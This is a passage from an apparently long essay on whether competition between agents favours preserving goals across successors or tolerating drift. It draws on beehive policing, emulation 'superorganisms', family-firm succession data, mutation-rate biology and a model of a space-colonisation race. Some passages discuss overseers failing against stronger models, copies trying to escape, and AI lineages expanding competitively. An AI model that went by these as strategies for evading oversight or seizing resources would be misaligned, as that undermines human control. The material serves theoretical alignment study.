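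An agent can get cooperation through shared interest, but then it has to find or build delegates that want what it wants. Enforcement can also produce cooperation, and it only requires the agent to notice what its delegates do and make cheating unprofitable.

The enforcers an agent relies on don't have to share its goals. A honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg would herself gain by laying eggs. The queen's sons survive because the workers' interests conflict with one another. An agent could similarly reward its delegates for reporting one another, though this would fail if they all agreed to keep quiet.

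Enforcement can even create a shared interest. When an animal produces eggs or sperm, each chromosome in a pair normally has an equal chance of ending up in any given egg or sperm. A chromosome that can't improve those odds can spread only by helping the whole animal have more offspring. A business does something similar if it pays every partner an equal share of the profits.

Bodies and colonies are therefore evidence for policing conduct as much as for preserving goals. They show that groups can lose a great deal to internal conflict, but a dynast can prevent much of that loss by policing its delegates, whatever they value. A dynast that does this gains an advantage over a goal-preserving rival only if policing delegates takes fewer resources than making them share its goals.

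This might not be true if the delegates are very capable. In most of the games that Engels and colleagues studied, overseers would rarely succeed against much stronger models. An agent that can't reliably catch its delegates cheating has more to gain from delegates that don't want to cheat. But it would also find it hard to check what its delegates want, unless it could copy ones it already trusted.

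Enforcement also stops when the enforcer is gone. Honeybee workers stop policing once they lose their queen, and many start laying eggs. An agent that hands all its power to a successor can't punish the successor afterwards. It could leave some power with a separate group of guards, but then it would have to trust the guards. So a goal-preserving agent can use policing to control its delegates, but it still needs a successor that shares its goals.

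### Could groups of identical minds gain more?

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that shared goals would be especially valuable to emulations, software models that reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains. He expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

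Part of the advantage comes from deleting copies freely. A group could save an emulation when it was rested and concentrating well, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times over. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the best. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

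Copying would also make it easier to find out what delegates want. The group could test one saved emulation exhaustively, and the results would apply to every new copy. Experience might later change a copy's values, but members could agree to be replaced before that happened, much as an animal keeps its germ line separate from the cells that do its work. Such a group could avoid making too many copies of itself even without a law against it, and could staff an army or police force with members who shared the same aims.

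In a market where wages barely cover the rent of a computer, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid everyone else. But Shulman also warns that competition this intense could force groups to adopt changes that raise productivity but might alter their values.

Identical values would make the copies rivals if each one wanted power for itself, like Salib's copies that each want to bend metal personally.

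In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of these gains. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. A society of emulations would need property rights anyway to stop theft between unrelated groups, and applying them within a group of copies would cost little more. Hanson adds that the most successful species and organisations share values closely only on a small scale. A single brain's values are more unified than a family's, and a firm's more than a nation's.

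He also argues that replacing copies could slow innovation. If copies spend years adapting to different jobs, it may be hard to combine what they have learned in one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's group could save a new version after each period of training, but would then have to check whether training had changed that version's values. Frequent replacement would therefore work best for short, repetitive tasks.

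A dynast could also use this method by filling its workforce with copies of itself that all want the family to rule. It could still hand power to an untested successor when a better design became available. If the successor did the same, each generation would have a loyal workforce, even if no two generations shared any other goal. Goal preservation would give a rival an extra advantage only when delegates from different generations had to work together.

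## What happens when human organisations insist on like-minded successors?

With the emulations Shulman describes, an organisation could staff itself with copies of one trusted mind. Human organisations have to choose from the people available, and the most loyal candidate is often not the most able. Economists can use family firms' accounts to measure what happens to profits when an owner hands control to a relative or an outsider.

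An owner who considers only family members as successors has far fewer candidates. If ability is distributed at random and the owner can judge it perfectly, the better of two children will on average be more able than 67% of people, while the best of 100 managers will be more able than 99%.

Relatives don't always share the owner's goals. A manager who has worked for the firm for 30 years may believe in the owner's plans more than the owner's son does. Studies of family firms therefore measure what owners give up by using kinship as a rough substitute for shared goals.

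### How far do profits fall under family heirs?

Simply comparing firms run by heirs with firms run by outsiders could be misleading, because a family may be keener to keep control when it expects the firm to do well. *Inside the Family Firm*, by Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2007), deals with this by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. Danish firms were more likely to stay under family management if that child was a boy. A child's sex is a matter of chance and seems unlikely to affect profits except through the choice of successor.

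Suppose that 40% of chief executives with a first-born son hand over to a relative, compared with 30% of those with a first-born daughter. If profitability falls by 0.4 percentage points more in the first group, the additional 10% of firms that passed to a relative must account for the whole difference, so a family heir would reduce profitability by 4 percentage points.

The estimate for Denmark was similar. Operating profit as a percentage of assets fell by at least four percentage points when a relative rather than an outsider took over.

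The method works only if the first child's sex affects profits solely through the choice of successor. *Planning for Family Succession* (Domnisoru and Miller, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In Finland, self-employed people whose first child was a girl had 2.55% more children, and daughters in families that kept having children until they had a son got less experience working with their parents. The effect on family size seems too small to explain a fall of four points, but differences in how parents prepare their children might matter more.

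Domnisoru and Miller found no consistent fall in performance when a Finnish chief executive's child took over. Firms did worse under other relatives, such as spouses and siblings. The departing chief executive was about 62 on average when a child took over and 45 when another relative did, so the handovers to children were probably better planned. Earlier research they review also suggests that preparation matters. In Norway, the losses came largely from sons who had never worked outside the family firm. A Swedish study found no loss.

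### What does it cost to trust an outsider?

An owner who hires an outsider has to allow for the possibility that the manager has other aims. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting agency cost into three parts:

- Monitoring costs are what the owner spends on watching and restricting the manager, for example by paying for audits.
- Bonding costs are what the manager gives up to reassure the owner, for example by accepting a contract that limits what he can do.
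- Residual loss is what the owner still loses because some of the manager's decisions don't serve the owner's interests.

A successor who fully shared the owner's goals would avoid agency costs. Suppose an outside manager could earn a firm 10% a year, but agency costs would reduce that to 7%. A completely loyal heir who could earn 8% would be a better choice, but one who could earn only 6% would not.

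The Danish results suggest that heirs' loyalty didn't make up for their lower ability, at least as measured by profit. But a family may also want to keep its name on the factory or protect jobs in its home town. An heir who does so may serve the family's goals better than a more profitable outsider, just as A's smaller line could devote more resources to its founder's goals than B's larger one.

### Can a family adopt a more able heir?

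Japanese business families can choose successors from more people without giving up family control. They can marry a daughter to a talented manager, adopt him as a son, or both. An adopted son takes the family name and can become head of the family, and his children can inherit the position. If the owner with two children could also consider ten possible sons-in-law, the best of the 12 would on average be more able than 92% of people.

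Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues (2013), in *Adoptive expectations*, followed 1,367 listed Japanese companies between 1962 and 2000. Average operating profit, as a percentage of assets, depended on who was in charge:

| Who ran the firm | Profitability |
|---|---|
| Founder | 7.12% |
| Adopted son or son-in-law | 5.81% |
| Blood heir | 4.57% |
| No founding family in control | 4.24% |
| Professional manager, with the family still a major shareholder | 3.75% |

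The figure for founders overstates their advantage, because only exceptional firms reach the stock market while their founders still run them. The comparison between heirs is more useful. When control changed hands, profitability rose by 2.2 percentage points more under an adopted son or son-in-law than under a blood heir, and by 3 points more than under a professional manager. Blood heirs also did slightly better than professional managers. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the possibility of adoption removes the least able sons from the succession and makes the others work harder.

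The families also had time to judge a candidate before giving him control. Osamu Matsuda married into the family behind Suzuki Motors in 1958, when he was 28, and took its name. He joined the board at 33 and became president at 48. The family could observe him for 20 years while other people ran the firm.

A family can also reward a successor's loyalty. A new adopted son or son-in-law controlled shares worth about $87 million on average. Such heirs typically led their firms for 18 years, as blood heirs did, compared with about six years for professional managers in family firms. But families still had to pass over their own sons, and some daughters had to accept marriages they didn't want. One daughter facing such a marriage said that these husbands were outsiders who could never be fully trusted.

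The evidence for this arrangement is thin, since only 42 of the 425 handovers were to adopted sons or sons-in-law. Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, also point out that the analysis left out 117 handovers within seven years of a previous one. They checked seven heirs whom Mehrotra and colleagues had used as examples, and found that four had never been adopted and the other three had been adopted before the study period. They conclude that arranged marriage mattered more than adoption.

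The firms' success may also have attracted the talented sons-in-law, rather than resulted from them. A capable manager has more reason to marry into a thriving firm, and a son who can live well on its dividends has less reason to want the top job. Mehrotra and colleagues tried to allow for reverse causation and found broadly similar results, but their critics wanted a comparison of profits at the time of the marriage, since the marriage may come decades before the handover.

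The advantage also seems to have disappeared over time. Blind and Lottanti von Mandach cite research in which firms run by sons-in-law were more profitable than non-family firms only until 1985, and other work in which, in the 1990s, firms run by sons-in-law did worse than those run by blood sons. By then far fewer Japanese marriages were arranged, so families had less opportunity to choose sons-in-law for their talent. If this explains the decline, it supports the idea that careful selection produced the earlier advantage.

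### Do organisations benefit from keeping their original purpose?

A loyal successor may be valuable partly because it provides continuity. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection tends to favour organisations that are slow to change. Customers, investors and staff prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. This requires repeating the same routines day after day, which makes an organisation hard to change. If it changes core features, such as its stated goals or main technology, it loses much of this reliability and, like a new organisation, is more likely to fail.

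James Baron, Hannan and Diane Burton tested part of this argument in 2001 on young technology firms in Silicon Valley. Founders often have a definite model of how to employ people, including whether staff should stay out of attachment to the company or interest in the work. When leaders changed this model, more employees left, which harmed the firm's later performance. Firms already in trouble may be more likely to change their model, which makes it harder to tell how much harm the change itself does.

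Change can also help. Savings and loan associations in California mostly made home loans until new laws and economic conditions transformed their industry. A 1992 study by Heather Haveman found that associations that moved into other kinds of business could improve their finances and chances of survival, particularly if the new business used skills they already had.

These results are consistent if stability helps until conditions change so much that the old routines stop working. But neither study isolates the effect of changing final values. A savings association that starts making business loans may still have the same goals, and a technology firm can change how it treats its staff without changing its goals. The studies show that disruption can hurt an organisation and that adapting can be worth the disruption, but this applies to changes in methods as much as to changes in goals.

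### Why do organisations drift even when their members foresee it?

An organisation can lose its purpose even if none of its members changes their mind. Gieczewski (2020), in *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations*, models organisations that people can freely join and leave, such as cities and trade unions. Each person has an ideal policy, which is a point on a line. In every period the members vote on a policy, and then everyone decides whether to belong. In a simple version, someone whose ideal is *α* gets a benefit of

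*C* − (*α* − *x*)²

from belonging under policy *x*, and nothing from staying out. *C* is the value of belonging when the policy is exactly right. People join if the policy is close enough to their ideal, so each policy determines who will vote on the next one.

Suppose a town with a local tax rate of 20% attracts people whose median voter would prefer 18%. A rate of 18% would attract a slightly different population, whose median voter would prefer 16%, and so on until the rate settles at 10%. The original median voter may prefer 20% to 10%, so if she can see where the first cut will lead, she seems to have a good reason to oppose it.

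Gieczewski shows that under fairly general conditions the tax rate will still fall to 10% if the town can change it by very small amounts. A tiny cut benefits the median voter immediately. It also gives control to a new median voter, who wants almost exactly what she wants and so will make almost the same choices. If the cut is small enough, the immediate benefit is greater than the harm from losing control. The next median voter is in the same position, so the cuts continue until the median voter is satisfied with the current rate.

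Members who care about the future slow the drift in an organisation's policy but don't stop it. Suppose the median member's ideal policy is always 30% closer to the final policy than the current policy is. If members care only about the present, the policy moves about half of the way in two votes. If they vote often, Gieczewski's formula implies that moving that far takes about 18 years when they discount the future by 5% a year, and about 92 years when they discount it by 1%.

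The power to exclude people may not stop the drift. In another version of the model, each policy determines who will hold power next, whether or not other people want to join. For example, the richest citizens might want to extend the vote to people slightly poorer than themselves, who would then want to extend it a little further. If every income limit is possible, small extensions eventually lead to full democracy. But if the only options are to give the vote to landowners, to all taxpayers or to everyone, each extension is large, and current voters may refuse it indefinitely. An organisation might therefore protect its purpose with a charter that members can replace entirely but not amend.

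This may partly explain why the values of the foundations Christiano described move back towards those of the people available to hire. A board that chose each change carefully could still end up with an organisation its founders would not have supported.

### Are the most powerful societies the least strict about values?

Some people who argue that drift-tolerant agents would win also cite whole societies as evidence. Many governments have tried to control what people say and believe, but the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest. These people infer that enforcing values is a competitive disadvantage for humans, and that death and the inability to read one another's minds are not the only reasons human values change.

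Some countries that strictly control opinion are weak, but others are powerful. North Korea is probably among the strictest, and it is poor. China also censors heavily, but it is one of the two most powerful countries. Many tolerant countries have little power. A country's strength also depends on its population, natural resources, location and economic policies, and there are too few great powers to separate the effect of any one factor.

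The causation could also be reversed. A government may tolerate dissent because it is rich and secure, or suppress it because it is weak and fears being overthrown. Strict governments may also be trying to keep particular people in power, whatever those people come to value. In that case, they resemble the dynast more than a goal-preserving agent.

Strictness is a poor measure of how well a society preserves its values. Censorship makes it harder for people to report problems and share discoveries, so it could weaken a country even if stable values were an advantage. A tolerant society may preserve some values effectively through its schools, courts and constitution, without much force. A comparison of strict and tolerant societies therefore provides more evidence about one method of preserving values than about the cost of having stable ones.

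Better evidence about societies or firms might still not apply to artificial agents, because human organisations can't copy their members. They have to recruit people who already have values, and replace everyone within a few decades. In Gieczewski's model, the drift disappears if the membership never changes, because the median member's ideal wins the first vote and stays in force. An agent that filled every position with faithful copies of itself would also have an unchanging membership, and it would not have to accept less able workers to get loyal ones.

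An agent's position is closer to a family firm's when it wants a successor more capable than any copy of itself. It may then have to choose between a few designs whose goals it can check and many whose goals it can't, as a Danish owner chose between a few children and many professional managers. A long trial like Osamu Matsuda's would be less useful to the agent if a rival could design a better successor before the trial ended.

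## Does selection work against goal stability itself?

An agent may become less competitive each time it insists on a like-minded successor, as a family firm may when it chooses a relative over a better manager. But this doesn't settle whether stable goals become rarer as competition continues, because competition can favour any of three things without favouring the others. It can favour a particular final value, so that more agents come to want, say, expansion. It can favour the class of drift-tolerant agents, which accept successors without checking what they value, so that their lines control more resources, whatever the later members are like. Or it can favour the trait of drift tolerance itself, so that more agents come to have it.

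In the blog post *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, humanity's descendants, whether biological or artificial, will simply know that they want more descendants. Evolution already selects creatures that behave roughly as if they wanted many descendants in the long run, but humans do this through a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand. Hanson expects a simple goal to win because it is easier to apply in varied and changing environments. He allows that maximising reproduction might also serve other values in some environments, but thinks such an arrangement would be hard to maintain.

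An agent that wants descendants has a reason to make sure its successors want them too, since a successor that didn't would probably leave fewer. If competition favours this goal, it should also favour agents that pass it on reliably. Selection would then work against most final goals while making this one more stable.

### Do more successors mean more of the founder's values?

Suppose a drift-tolerant agent leaves two successors, each with a 90% chance of sharing its values. A goal-preserving agent uses some of its resources for checks, so it leaves 1.9 successors on average, but each has a 99.9% chance of sharing its values. After ten generations, the drift-tolerant founder has 1,024 descendants and the goal-preserving founder has about 613. But only about 357 of the 1,024 still have their founder's values, compared with about 607 of the 613.

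Both gaps widen with time. After 100 generations, the drift-tolerant founder has about 170 times as many descendants as the goal-preserving founder, but the goal-preserving founder has about 200 times as many that share their founder's values. Competition has favoured drift-tolerant agents as a class but worked against their founder's values.

Each generation, the number of agents with the founder's values is multiplied by a growth factor, which is the number of successors per agent times the chance that each successor shares those values. This factor is 1.8 for the drift-tolerant line and 1.898 for the goal-preserving one. The checks would no longer help spread the founder's values if more than 94.9% of unchecked successors kept them.

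These figures leave out successors that regain the founder's values by chance. That makes little difference if there are many possible values. If there were only two, drifting successors would often change back, and after about 12 generations the drift-tolerant founder would catch up even if we counted only the agents that share its values.

The example also assumes that agents whose values have changed compete as well as the rest. Suppose instead that each leaves fewer than 1.898 successors, more than about 5% below the two it would otherwise leave. The goal-preserving line then outgrows both the changed part of the drift-tolerant line and the unchanged part, which grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation, and it eventually makes up nearly the whole population. So with these numbers, selection works against preserving goals only if a typical change in values reduces an agent's competitiveness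 by less than about 5%.

### Do successors inherit drift tolerance?

A habit can spread something else without spreading itself. Hanson gives the example of someone whose habits make the colour purple more common. If purple doesn't help those habits reproduce, they will become rarer, and eventually purple will too. Similarly, an agent that tolerates goal drift doesn't spread that tolerance if its successors, however powerful, insist on preserving their own goals.

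Let *x* be the share of resources that goal-preserving agents hold, *s* the fraction of growth they lose to preservation in each generation, and *m* the rate at which drift-tolerant agents produce goal-preserving successors. By the replicator equation, slower growth reduces *x* at the rate *sx*(1 − *x*). Conversion increases it at the rate *m*(1 − *x*). The overall change is therefore

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)(*m* − *sx*)

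The gains and losses balance when the goal-preserving share is *m*/*s*, so the share settles there if *m* is less than *s* and otherwise rises towards 100%.

If preservation reduces growth by 2% and 0.1% of drift-tolerant agents' successors are goal-preserving, the goal-preserving share of resources settles at 5%. If better methods reduce the loss to 0.05%, goal-preserving agents take over, although they still grow more slowly than their rivals. Starting from a share of zero, they hold half of all resources after about 800 generations and 90% after about 3,400.

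The result depends on how often agents whose values drift begin to preserve their goals. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that most goals give a capable agent a reason to preserve them. If they are right, many successors with new values should start preserving them. In the earlier example, preservation reduces the number of successors by 5%, and 10% of unchecked successors have new values. If one in ten of the successors with new values preserves them, *m* is 1% and the goal-preserving share settles at 20%. If half do, *m* is 5% and goal-preserving agents eventually take over.

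But *m* could also be close to zero, if a dynast's successors changed their tastes in everything except their desire for powerful heirs.

Goal preservation sometimes fails because a successor with the wrong values gets past the checks and then preserves those values as strictly as its predecessor preserved the old ones. Over many generations, even rare failures of this kind would change the values of most lineages, but every lineage would still be goal-preserving. Selection could therefore favour goal preservation without protecting any particular goal for long.

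A failure can also produce a drift-tolerant successor. If this happens at a rate *u*, the goal-preserving share *x* loses a further *ux* and never reaches 100%. In the example where goal-preserving agents took over, a failure rate of 0.01% would hold their share at about 85%, and a rate of 0.1% would hold it at about 44%. In the example where they settled at 5%, the higher failure rate would reduce their share only to 4.8%.

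### Why do mutation rates tend to fall?

Biologists study a similar problem when they ask how mutation rates evolve. Some genes affect how accurately a cell copies its DNA. Such a gene can spread or disappear because of the mutations it causes or prevents elsewhere in the genome, even if it has no other effect on the organism.

Suppose that 1% of a well-adapted organism's offspring carry a mutation that eventually eliminates their line. A gene that halves this rate gives its carriers about 0.5% more healthy offspring per generation. After 100 generations, organisms with the gene have about 1.65 times as many healthy descendants as those without it.

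Mathematical models show that this advantage is very general. Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman (2017) proved in *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination* that selection favours lower rates of all three processes when a population is near equilibrium and selection stays constant. Recombination is the reshuffling of genes between chromosomes. According to *The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments* (2011), Marc Feldman and colleagues kept finding this pattern, called the reduction principle, in the 1970s. Samuel Karlin and James McGregor proposed a rival "Mean Fitness Principle", but only the reduction principle remained unfalsified.

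*Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* explains that if the mutation rate is already as low as possible, no variant with a different rate can invade a large, randomly mating population under these conditions. *Implications of the Reduction Principle for Cosmological Natural Selection* applies the idea to hypothetical universes that produce other universes, and in its model the most faithful law of inheritance comes to dominate.

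These results apply to values only if a change in values makes an agent less competitive, as a harmful mutation does to an organism. So if one final value becomes the most competitive and conditions stay constant, agents that pass it on faithfully should spread, unless fidelity takes too many resources.

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced mutation rates to zero. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* describes three influences on the rate. Harmful mutations favour lower rates, beneficial ones favour higher rates, and accurate copying takes time and energy.

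Chance also limits how far selection can reduce mutation rates. Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis holds that once mutations are rare, reducing them further brings too small an advantage for selection to act on reliably. "Drift" here means genetic drift, or random changes in how common a gene is, not value drift.

A new gene with an advantage of one part in 100,000 is only about 5% more likely to take over a population of 10,000 than a gene with no effect. In a population of a million, it is ten times as likely. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that mutation rates vary roughly a thousandfold between species and tend to be lower in larger populations. It also found that bacteria without one of their main repair systems quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, which suggests that cells had room to copy more accurately. But *What sets the mutation rate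 of a cell type* questions whether the drift barrier explains differences among mammals.

A small number of competitors could similarly protect goal-preserving agents from selection. Suppose 100 equally large agents compete until one line has taken over, and births and deaths are as random as in standard models of animal populations. An agent with a 0.1% disadvantage would have a 0.95% chance of founding the winning line, compared with 1% for an agent with no disadvantage. But large artificial agents might grow much more steadily than animal families, in which case luck would matter less.

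### What if the environment keeps changing?

In 1970 the biologist Egbert Leigh showed that a changing environment can favour a mutation rate above zero. *The Fixation Probability of Rare Mutators in Finite Asexual Populations* (Wylie, Ghim and colleagues, 2008) describes his model, in which an environment regularly alternates between two states that favour different versions of a gene. Just after a change, lines with a high mutation rate gain because they contain more of the newly favoured version. Once that version is common, they lose because they keep producing the other one. In the long run, no other mutation rate can displace one equal to the rate at which the environment changes.

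*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* (Palmer and Feldman, 2012) simulated seven lines with mutation rates between one in 100 and one in 100 million. All began with the wrong version of a gene, and the right version increased reproductive success by 10%. In a constant environment with an unlimited population, the line with the highest mutation rate led by generation 100. The next highest peaked around generation 1,000, and lines with progressively lower rates then took the lead in turn. When the environment switched at random every 1,000 generations on average, the line with a mutation rate of one in 1,000 eventually won. Switching every 10,000 generations on average favoured a rate of one in 10,000, and switching every 100,000 favoured one in 100,000.

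In a constant environment with a population of 100,000, the two most faithful lines nearly always died out within about 200 generations. They adapted too slowly at the start to survive until their fidelity became an advantage. A line of goal-preserving agents could likewise lose before the harm from its rivals' drifting values accumulated.

It is much less clear that a changing environment would favour changing values. In these models, a line can adapt only when a mutation gives it the right gene. An agent can adapt by changing its strategy while keeping its values, as the merchant did when she sent her ships to another port but still wanted her theatre. Changing conditions would favour value drift only if agents often failed to adapt their strategies, or if rivals rewarded some final values directly, for instance by trading only with agents that had them.

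Even where some mutation would be best in the long run, selection may not find the best rate. *On the relationship between mutation rates and growth rates* (1993) shows that in a changing environment growth is highest at some mutation rate above zero, but that zero is always a local maximum. A population that starts with a low rate can evolve towards zero because each small increase slows its growth. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* found that populations of digital organisms evolved mutation rates that were not the best for long-term adaptation, even when the environment changed periodically. By analogy, agents that already copy their goals almost perfectly might keep doing so even if more drift would eventually help their lineages.

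### Why did high-mutation bacteria spread and then decline?

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) has followed 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for tens of thousands of generations. According to the LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*, six of the 12 had evolved into "hypermutators" by generation 50,000. Mutations had damaged their genes for DNA repair or related functions, which typically raised their mutation rate about 100-fold.

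This increase did little immediate harm because the original strain was so accurate, with about one mutation in every 2,000 copies of its genome. A hypermutator had about one in every 20, so most of its offspring still had no new mutation, and its overall disadvantage was about 1%.

New hypermutators kept appearing faster than selection could remove them all. In an example from the LTEE, they make up 0.05% of a population, but each is 100 times as likely as an ordinary cell to produce the next beneficial mutation that takes over, so together they have about a 5% chance of producing it. When such a mutation spreads, the damaged repair gene spreads with it, because these bacteria reproduce without sex and pass on their whole genome together. After 14 beneficial mutations have spread, the chance that at least one came from a hypermutator is just over 50%. Once a hypermutator line has taken over,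 it is hard to displace because it is also likely to produce the next beneficial mutation that spreads.

Wylie and colleagues explain why harmful mutations need not prevent this, even though they vastly outnumber beneficial ones. A harmful mutation usually removes only one individual and its few descendants, while a beneficial one can spread to the whole population. A drift-tolerant line might similarly gain from trying many unchecked designs, because one outstanding success could outweigh many failures. But this works only if each failure does little damage, and a powerful successor that attacked its siblings could do much more damage than a sick bacterium.

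The advantage of a high mutation rate shrank as the bacteria adapted and found fewer improvements. In *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, Wielgoss, Barrick and Tenaillon (2013) traced one population in which a mutation had raised the rate about 150-fold. Two separate lineages later reduced it by about 40% to 60%. According to data from the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, this cut the disadvantage of the high rate from about 1% to 0.5%, but left the rate far above the original. Returning to the original rate would have reduced the disadvantage by only another 0.5%, while giving up most of the remaining chance of a useful mutation. In *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) found that different genes that raise or lower mutation rates had taken over in different populations.

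Mutation rates can also be too high to help adaptation. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* found this by letting populations evolve at a range of rates.

### Can a good design spread without drift tolerance?

Hypermutators benefited from the useful mutations they produced because the damaged repair gene was inherited along with those mutations. Sex breaks this link, since offspring can inherit a beneficial mutation without the gene that made it more likely. In simulations reported in *Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species*, relatively high mutation rates evolved mainly when the gene and the mutation were always inherited together, the environment changed fairly quickly, and at least 25% of mutations were beneficial. When the two could separate freely, high rates required rapid environmental change and 50% beneficial mutations,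 a far larger proportion than real organisms have.

Artificial agents could copy one another's designs, which would let an improvement spread without the drift tolerance that produced it. Suppose that a drift-tolerant line tries 1,000 unchecked successors and finds one with a much better method of planning. If goal-preserving rivals can copy the method without the successor's values, they gain the improvement without running the other 999 experiments. Copying would be harder if the method was distributed across a neural network's weights along with the successor's goals, or if its discoverer kept it secret.

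### Does competition favour an intermediate level of stability?

Some proponents of the argument that drift-tolerant agents would win expect competition to select an intermediate level of goal stability, not unlimited drift. Agents that give up too much to keep their successors faithful grow slowly, while agents with very unfaithful successors have few descendants like themselves.

A simple example shows how an intermediate level could be best. Suppose that an agent without checks leaves two successors, 10% of which have changed values, and that each 1% of growth it gives up for checks halves the proportion that change:

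| Growth given up for checks | Successors with changed values | Growth factor of agents with the founder's values |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.80 |
| 1% | 5% | 1.88 |
| 3% | 1.25% | 1.92 |
| 5% | 0.31% | 1.89 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.80 |

Giving up about 3% is best for the founder's values, and giving up 10% is no better than having no checks. A sensible goal-preserving agent would therefore choose an intermediate level of checking even without competition.

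But selection doesn't necessarily favour the 3% level. If agents with changed values compete just as well, the line with no checks has the most descendants, and selection pushes stability as low as possible. The 3% level wins a long competition only if changed values make agents sufficiently less competitive, or if something else penalises drift.

Even if the best level of stability is below perfect, values could drift substantially or stay almost locked in. At the best level in the table, about 28% of a founder's descendants would still have its values after 100 generations. If the same checks reduced growth by only a hundredth as much, about one successor in 7,000 would have changed values at the new best level, and nearly 99% of descendants would still have the founder's values after 100 generations.

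### Would frontiers favour less stable values?

Proponents speculate that the best level of goal stability depends on how close agents are to a frontier, meaning resources that nobody has claimed or used well. A frontier could be an unsettled region of space or a new class of ideas, such as a new kind of processor. Agents near a frontier can multiply quickly, so those that expand recklessly gain the most. Far from any frontier, resources are fixed and the average agent can only replace itself, so recklessness is less rewarding.

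The equation for the goal-preserving share makes this idea more precise. Suppose that checking each successor takes a month, and 1% of drift-tolerant agents' successors are goal-preserving. On a frontier where resources grow by 10% a month, the delay reduces a goal-preserving agent's resources by about 9% relative to its rivals' in each generation, and the goal-preserving share settles at about 11%. In a settled region where resources grow by 0.1% a month, the reduction is about 0.1%, and goal-preserving agents take over.

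A completely new kind of mind could be far more capable, but its novelty may also make its goals hard to check with existing methods. Agents may also find it harder to coordinate with their successors in unfamiliar territory. Whether a region is a frontier depends on the agent, since a more sophisticated agent may have plenty of room to expand in a region that another kind has used only lightly. Proponents therefore think new frontiers could keep the best level of goal stability below perfect for a very long time, though this depends on how long important discoveries continue.

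The bacterial evidence partly supports this idea. High mutation rates spread while many improvements were still available to the bacteria, and became less useful as those improvements ran out. But the useful mutations directly improved the bacteria's ability to grow. An agent on a frontier mainly needs better methods and designs, and changes in its values may be only a side effect of adopting them quickly. If so, frontiers would favour drift only while agents had no fast way to improve their abilities without also changing their goals.

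A later return to stability would not restore a founder's values. When the two *E. coli* lineages reduced their mutation rates, they kept most of the mutations they had accumulated. If a drift-tolerant line became goal-preserving after its frontier closed, it would likewise preserve the values it had by then.

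## How might a race for speed and growth displace values, and what could stop it?

Competition can leave people with a way of life that hardly any of them wanted. Assadi gives the rise of farming as an example. A given area fed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Nobody was in a position to decide whether this change happened, and most people would probably have rejected it, because early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease.

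Assadi calls this outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. This could happen because some practices give such an advantage that everyone has to adopt them. A hunter-gatherer who took up farming to avoid starving, for example, could still want everything he had wanted before. Competition could also change what agents want, so that even if they later gained control of the future, they would choose a different one than they would have originally. Only this second process involves value drift.

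### What happens if the fastest colonists win?

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to settle space. Small ships called seeds land at an "oasis", such as a star, build a colony and launch more seeds. The first seed to reach an empty oasis keeps it, because it would be hard to enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. The colonists have varied or changeable values, and each colony acts on its own.

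Under these conditions, the colonists with the highest average speed, counting the time they spend at each oasis, end up at the front. Let *R* be the resources a colony has available for seeds, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds

*G* = *R*/(*CA*)

new colonies on average. At the very front, *G* is 1. If it were higher, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, found slightly fewer colonies each, and pull ahead of the rest. The fastest colonists therefore use nearly everything they have to build ships that will be lost on the way.

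They also have a strong reason to build tougher ships. If a trillion seeds must set out for one to arrive, doubling the travel each can withstand reduces that number to a million, and doubling it again reduces it to a thousand.

Colonists who fall behind in this race, if they keep their ancestors' preferences, will hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation, and will ignore resources that take too long to exploit. Hanson suggests that a region could therefore look almost empty after a wave of colonists had passed through, with most of its starlight unused.

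Value drift plays only a small part in this model. It can produce the first colonists who value speed above all else, though such colonists might also exist from the start. After that, the fastest colonists stay ahead because their descendants keep valuing speed. If the descendants' values drifted towards comfort, they would fall behind.

Tolerating drift might still save the fastest colonists some resources. Suppose a colony normally launches a trillion seeds for one to arrive, the risk of loss is the same for every light year, and checking the seeds' goals uses 1% of the colony's resources. The colony can then launch 1% fewer seeds, but it can still expect one to arrive if each journey is about 0.04% shorter. This reduces the average speed of expansion by less than 0.04%. The checks might not delay the colony at all, since it could run them while it grew.

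In an endless universe, even this would eventually leave the careful colonists far behind. They might still settle what the fastest colonists had ignored, since Hanson notes that slower waves with different preferences could follow the first and use resources it passed over because they grow too slowly. A second wave that started from the same place at the same time and travelled at 79% of the speed of the first would cover about half the volume in any given time.

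### How much would it slow a ship to carry a goal?

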